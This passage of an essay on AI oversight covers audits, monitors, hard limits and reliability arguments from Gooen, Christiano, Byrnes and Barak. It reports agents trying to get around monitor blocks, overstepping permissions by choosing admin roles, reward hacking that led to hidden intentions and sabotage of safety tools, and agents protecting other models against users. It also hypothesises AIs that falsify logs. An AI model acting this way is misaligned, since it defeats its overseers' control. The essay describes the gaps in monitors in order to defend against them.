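| Checking every output | The filter rejects nearly all bad outputs, and attempts have no side effects | Proofs | Attempts on live websites |
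| Sampled audits | Errors repeat, and each does little harm | Wrong answers about refunds | A single leak |
| Retraining on live data | People soon recognise errors, and each does little harm | New kinds of customer question | The verdict on a new model |
| Handover when confidence is low | The agent is less confident when it is wrong | Unusual requests | Confidently invented policies |
| Hard limits on actions | A simple rule can describe the worst action | Large payments | False statements |

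When people do the checking, it matters what they check. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to act. Plans may simply need more changes, but they also show what the agent is trying to do, and users see far fewer of them than permission requests. A company could therefore have people review the plan and software review the individual steps.

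The right size for an audit depends on how many errors a company can accept before it finds one. If reviewers read a random 1% of outputs, a given kind of error will happen about 100 times on average before they see it. If the error is a wrong refund of $40, that comes to $4,000, which a large shop can afford. But if each error leaks one patient's medical records, about 100 patients will have been exposed. Reading 10% of outputs would reduce the average to ten leaks, which is still too many.

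Retraining needs a next time, and a company that wrongly releases a dangerous model may not get one.

Some evidence suggests that agents can tell when to hand a decision over. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

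Blocked actions can also trigger a handover, whatever the agent's own confidence. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its monitor has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. This rule suits an agent that keeps trying to get around a restriction, which was the behaviour behind most of the cases Anthropic reported in October 2026.

Hard limits are most useful when software can enforce them without interpreting anything. At Anthropic, someone once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. The monitor flagged the mismatch. A fixed list of roles Claude may assign would also have stopped it, even if the monitor had misinterpreted the request.

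Claude Code also has "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets to an outside server. Its monitor is designed never to approve these actions, and a user who wants to take one has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. But a model still has to identify the action as forbidden, so a hard deny is a weaker guarantee than removing the agent's ability to take it.

### Spending more on the riskiest actions

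A company that spends 100 times the usual amount on every AI action so that it can oversee them carefully will probably lose business to competitors that don't. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, argues that this is much less of a problem if the company spends the extra money only where a mistake could be catastrophic. The money could pay for more checks on each of those actions or for a more thoroughly vetted model.

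If a share f of actions costs m times the usual amount, the total rises by f(m−1). Spending 100 times as much on 0.1% of actions gives

$$0.001\times(100-1)=9.9\%.$$

This assumes that the company can identify the riskiest 0.1%. Suppose a screening program has to find them, and the expensive treatment prevents 99% of the harm from every risky action it covers. Excluding the cost of screening, the results would be as follows.

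| Risky actions missed | Ordinary actions flagged | Extra cost | Harm from risky actions prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 99% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 19% | 94% |
| 5% | 1% | 108% | 94% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 18% | 79% |

False alarms add a lot to the cost because there are 999 ordinary actions for every risky one. Missed risky actions barely change it, so a company that looks only at its bill won't notice that the screening is failing.

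Gooen suggests two ways to find the risky actions. One is to recognise important tasks, such as moving a major company's database. The other is to arrange the work so that dangerous steps can happen in only a few places, much as companies let a few trusted employees use the bank account and have everyone else send them requests. The second approach seems safer against a misaligned agent, because an agent without access can't make a payment by making it look routine.

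Some coding tools already check agents' actions selectively. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, says its automatic reviewer looks at only a small share of agents' actions and blocks about 4% of those. About 7% of chats that use this reviewer interrupt the user at least once.

Choosing a good criterion is difficult. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic's model classified 0.8% as irreversible. Spending 100 times as much on each of these would raise total spending by 79%, and much of the money would go on harmless actions, such as sending a customer an ordinary email. Irreversibility as a criterion would also miss some harmful actions that look reversible.

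Exemptions can also leave gaps in oversight. Claude Code's monitor doesn't review edits to files inside the user's project, because users can normally undo them. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The system missed 81% of risky actions, many of them made through such edits. The miss rate should be lower in ordinary work, but the test shows that risky actions can fall outside the categories that are checked.

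Gooen acknowledges that the approach would fail if risk were spread too widely across tasks, but doesn't expect this. Alignment research may be an exception. The release decision is obviously important, but the evidence for it comes from thousands of routine experiments and analyses. Spending 100 times as much on the final assessment won't help much if an agent has already distorted the results it depends on.

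### How a task changes class

A use can change class without any change to the model, most simply when a person stops reviewing the output. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. They seem to have partly replaced approving each step with watching for problems. Watching works when a long task starts to go wrong, but a single command can delete a database before anyone interrupts it.

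Oversight can also change while the official process stays the same. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. By the time Anthropic made automatic review the default that August, many users had already stopped reviewing individual actions.

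Automatic review may even have worked better than manual approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Even so, the figures are a reason to measure how many bad actions a reviewer stops before treating that reviewer as a filter.

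Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a restricted trial into normal use. It could apply the same requirement whenever it removes a human reviewer, even if the agent has been in use for years.

Growth in volume can change a use just as much. Suppose an agent gives wrong advice in 1% of its answers and nobody notices for a week. That means one or two wrong answers at 20 answers a day, but 14,000 at 200,000 a day.

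Ordinary software can leave little time to stop a failure. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, sent a flood of unintended orders to the stock market. A single mistaken order would have been a minor problem, but the firm took about 45 minutes to fix the fault, and by then the losses had ruined it.

The third route is for one model to serve both kinds of use. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was using Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other work by agents. Only some of this work has good automatic tests.

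Training can carry bad habits from one use to another. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025. A model learned to cheat in real coding environments used to develop Claude, then began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. Even if a filter makes cheating harmless within a search, training on the search's results could make the model worse at jobs that have no filter. The developers of a search can ignore the model's honesty only if they don't use the results to train a model for other work.

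An agent and its monitor are also more likely to fail together if they share a model. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that mislabel transcripts or protect another model against a user's instructions. In a shared model, such a tendency could both cause the agent's misconduct and distort the monitor's report of it.

A model may also run without its usual safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that the models in Anthropic's four break-ins ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that come with its released products. Developers leave these off to measure what a model can do, which is reasonable if the test environment is isolated, but in these tests it wasn't.

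### The value of narrow uses

Paul Christiano, who defined the low-stakes setting, sees value in concentrating on narrow uses, where AIs, however capable, pursue short-term goals of limited scope. People can then take advantage of work that is easier to check than to do. He thinks this could significantly delay the point at which alignment problems become fatal, though not indefinitely.

It might not work indefinitely, partly because training on short tasks could produce an AI with long-term aims. Suppose a company wants an AI to write good code for its website. The company could judge the code by reading it and the AI's explanation, and also by running it and checking the logs and users' reactions during the first hour. Running the code is usually more informative, but it also rewards an AI that falsifies the logs or deletes complaints.

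If the company discovers some of this tampering weeks later and trains the AI against it, the AI might learn not to tamper. But it might instead learn to avoid only the tampering that people would later discover, which requires planning well beyond the first hour. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that tampering of this kind becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same techniques.

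One critic expected that if an AI falsified its logs, companies would find and fix the cause, because such an AI will eventually harm the company that uses it, as a dishonest employee would. Christiano replied that if a problem is common enough to affect profits, a company can also quickly train away the visible examples. The critic's argument is weaker when other people suffer the harm, rather than the company, because the company then has less reason to look beyond the examples it can see.

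Christiano's warning about harm from many small steps applies to narrow uses too. Suppose safeguards forced any large change to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An audit could approve every piece, and none would exceed a limit on single actions. So someone would also have to track the total effect, such as how much of a company's money, code and computer access its agents control.

### When there is no second try

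Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the most important uses of AI won't be narrow. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he responds to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged AI researchers to adopt other engineers' safety practices and write detailed specifications.

Byrnes previously worked at an engineering firm that built equipment for extreme conditions, including a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. Engineers who build such equipment know exactly what it should do and what conditions it will face, and they understand it well enough to predict its performance from the properties of its parts. They then test it in many ways and compare the measurements with their predictions, so that a surprising result can reveal something they overlooked.

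Byrnes doubts that anyone can specify in advance the work of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could found and run an innovative company on its own. When Jeff Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have written instructions for running its cloud computing business, because that kind of business didn't exist yet. An AI that invents new businesses would be valuable because those businesses are new, which is also why nobody could specify its work in advance.

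It would also have to behave well the first time it had a real chance to take control. The probe's engineers could test their sensor against heat and radiation on Earth, but they couldn't try it in the sun's atmosphere first. Similarly, developers can't safely give millions of highly capable AI systems the freedom to reshape the world just to see what they do. Nate Soares had made the related argument in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that parts of a system's design will depend on a theory of cognition working on the first high-stakes attempt.

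Byrnes calls engineering practices the minimum needed to make success very difficult instead of hopeless, but says nobody knows how to apply them to AGI. The probe's sensor worked on its first real use, so first attempts can succeed when engineers understand a system well enough.

Several readers thought that less ambitious engineering would still help, just as safer cars help without solving every problem that traffic causes. One gave the example of making a single response from a language model resist certain attacks 99.99% of the time.

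Byrnes answered that a car could be 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and fail most of the time at high speed in cold rain. High reliability in one setting doesn't show that a system will be reliable in another. This is a strong objection to using test results from narrow tasks as evidence about a far more autonomous AI, but a weaker objection to improving a customer service agent that a company can test on its customers' real questions.

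Another reader suggested redundancy, since a company would have a datacentre of AI systems rather than a single AI chief executive. If 99.9% of them were aligned, or all of them were aligned 99.9% of the time, engineers could use known methods for building reliable systems from unreliable parts.

Extra copies would help if they failed independently, but they would add little if the same rare situation made them all fail, as with the ten safety studies that shared a flaw.

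A third reader recommended methods that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed for preventing industrial accidents. Engineers list the outcomes they must prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, instead of specifying everything a system should do. For example, if lightning must never strike a device, they have to keep it indoors during thunderstorms.

Byrnes had anticipated part of this reply, arguing that a capable AI will find loopholes in a list of prohibitions if it follows only their letter. If it reliably follows their spirit, it doesn't need a long list, because "Don't do bad things" would be enough. This objection applies mainly when the AI has to interpret the prohibitions, and not to a payment limit that separate software enforces, provided the agent can't get around the software.

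The replies are most convincing for work that companies already give to agents, where they can measure many failures and restrict dangerous actions. Byrnes's argument is most convincing for judging a powerful new model and for handing whole organisations over to AI. Both positions can be right, but a company could mistakenly treat success at routine work as evidence that it is ready for the decisions Byrnes has in mind.

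### Trusted too early

Barak is more optimistic than Byrnes about alignment. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025), he predicts that developers will be able to train very capable AI systems to follow instructions and report honestly on what they do. He still worries more about partial success than total failure. Developers might reach an "uncanny valley", in which AI seems safe enough to deploy but has dangerous flaws that people discover too late.

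Better reliability could lead to more harm. Suppose an industry makes 100 million important decisions a year and gives more of them to AI as the AI improves.

| AI's failure rate | Decisions given to AI | Failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 million | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 60 million | 6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95 million | 950 |

The AI causes the most failures at the middle level, where it is ten times as reliable as before but handles 30 times as many decisions. Using it there may still be better than leaving the decisions to people, if people would have made more mistakes. But it could be worse if its failures are more severe or tend to happen all at once.

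How long the dangerous period lasts depends on how quickly reliability improves. Barak compares alignment with cryptography, where a somewhat longer key can make an attack enormously harder. Nobody knows whether extra training or computing will improve AI reliability as dramatically. But one engineer who replied to Byrnes had found that in large cloud systems, each improvement beyond about 99.9% reliability cost far more than the last and made it harder to add features or make quick changes.

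Barak thinks companies can use AI in some sensitive work. He compares current models to employees with known skills and a small chance of doing something completely crazy. A company could use such a model to look for unusual activity in a datacentre, as long as the model adds to the existing security and doesn't replace people. Letting it carry out large training runs with little supervision would be very different.

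He also sees a danger in keeping the best models inside the company that built them. A model used to train its successor could pass on its flaws, and without outside users, it would miss many of the unexpected situations that can expose them. Releasing the model would expose more flaws, but some of them could harm the public.

Barak wants developers to reach several nines of reliability, such as 99.999%, before they deploy AI in applications that require it. Competition could push a company to deploy its model long before it has completed the roughly 300,000 tests without a failure needed to show 99.999% reliability.
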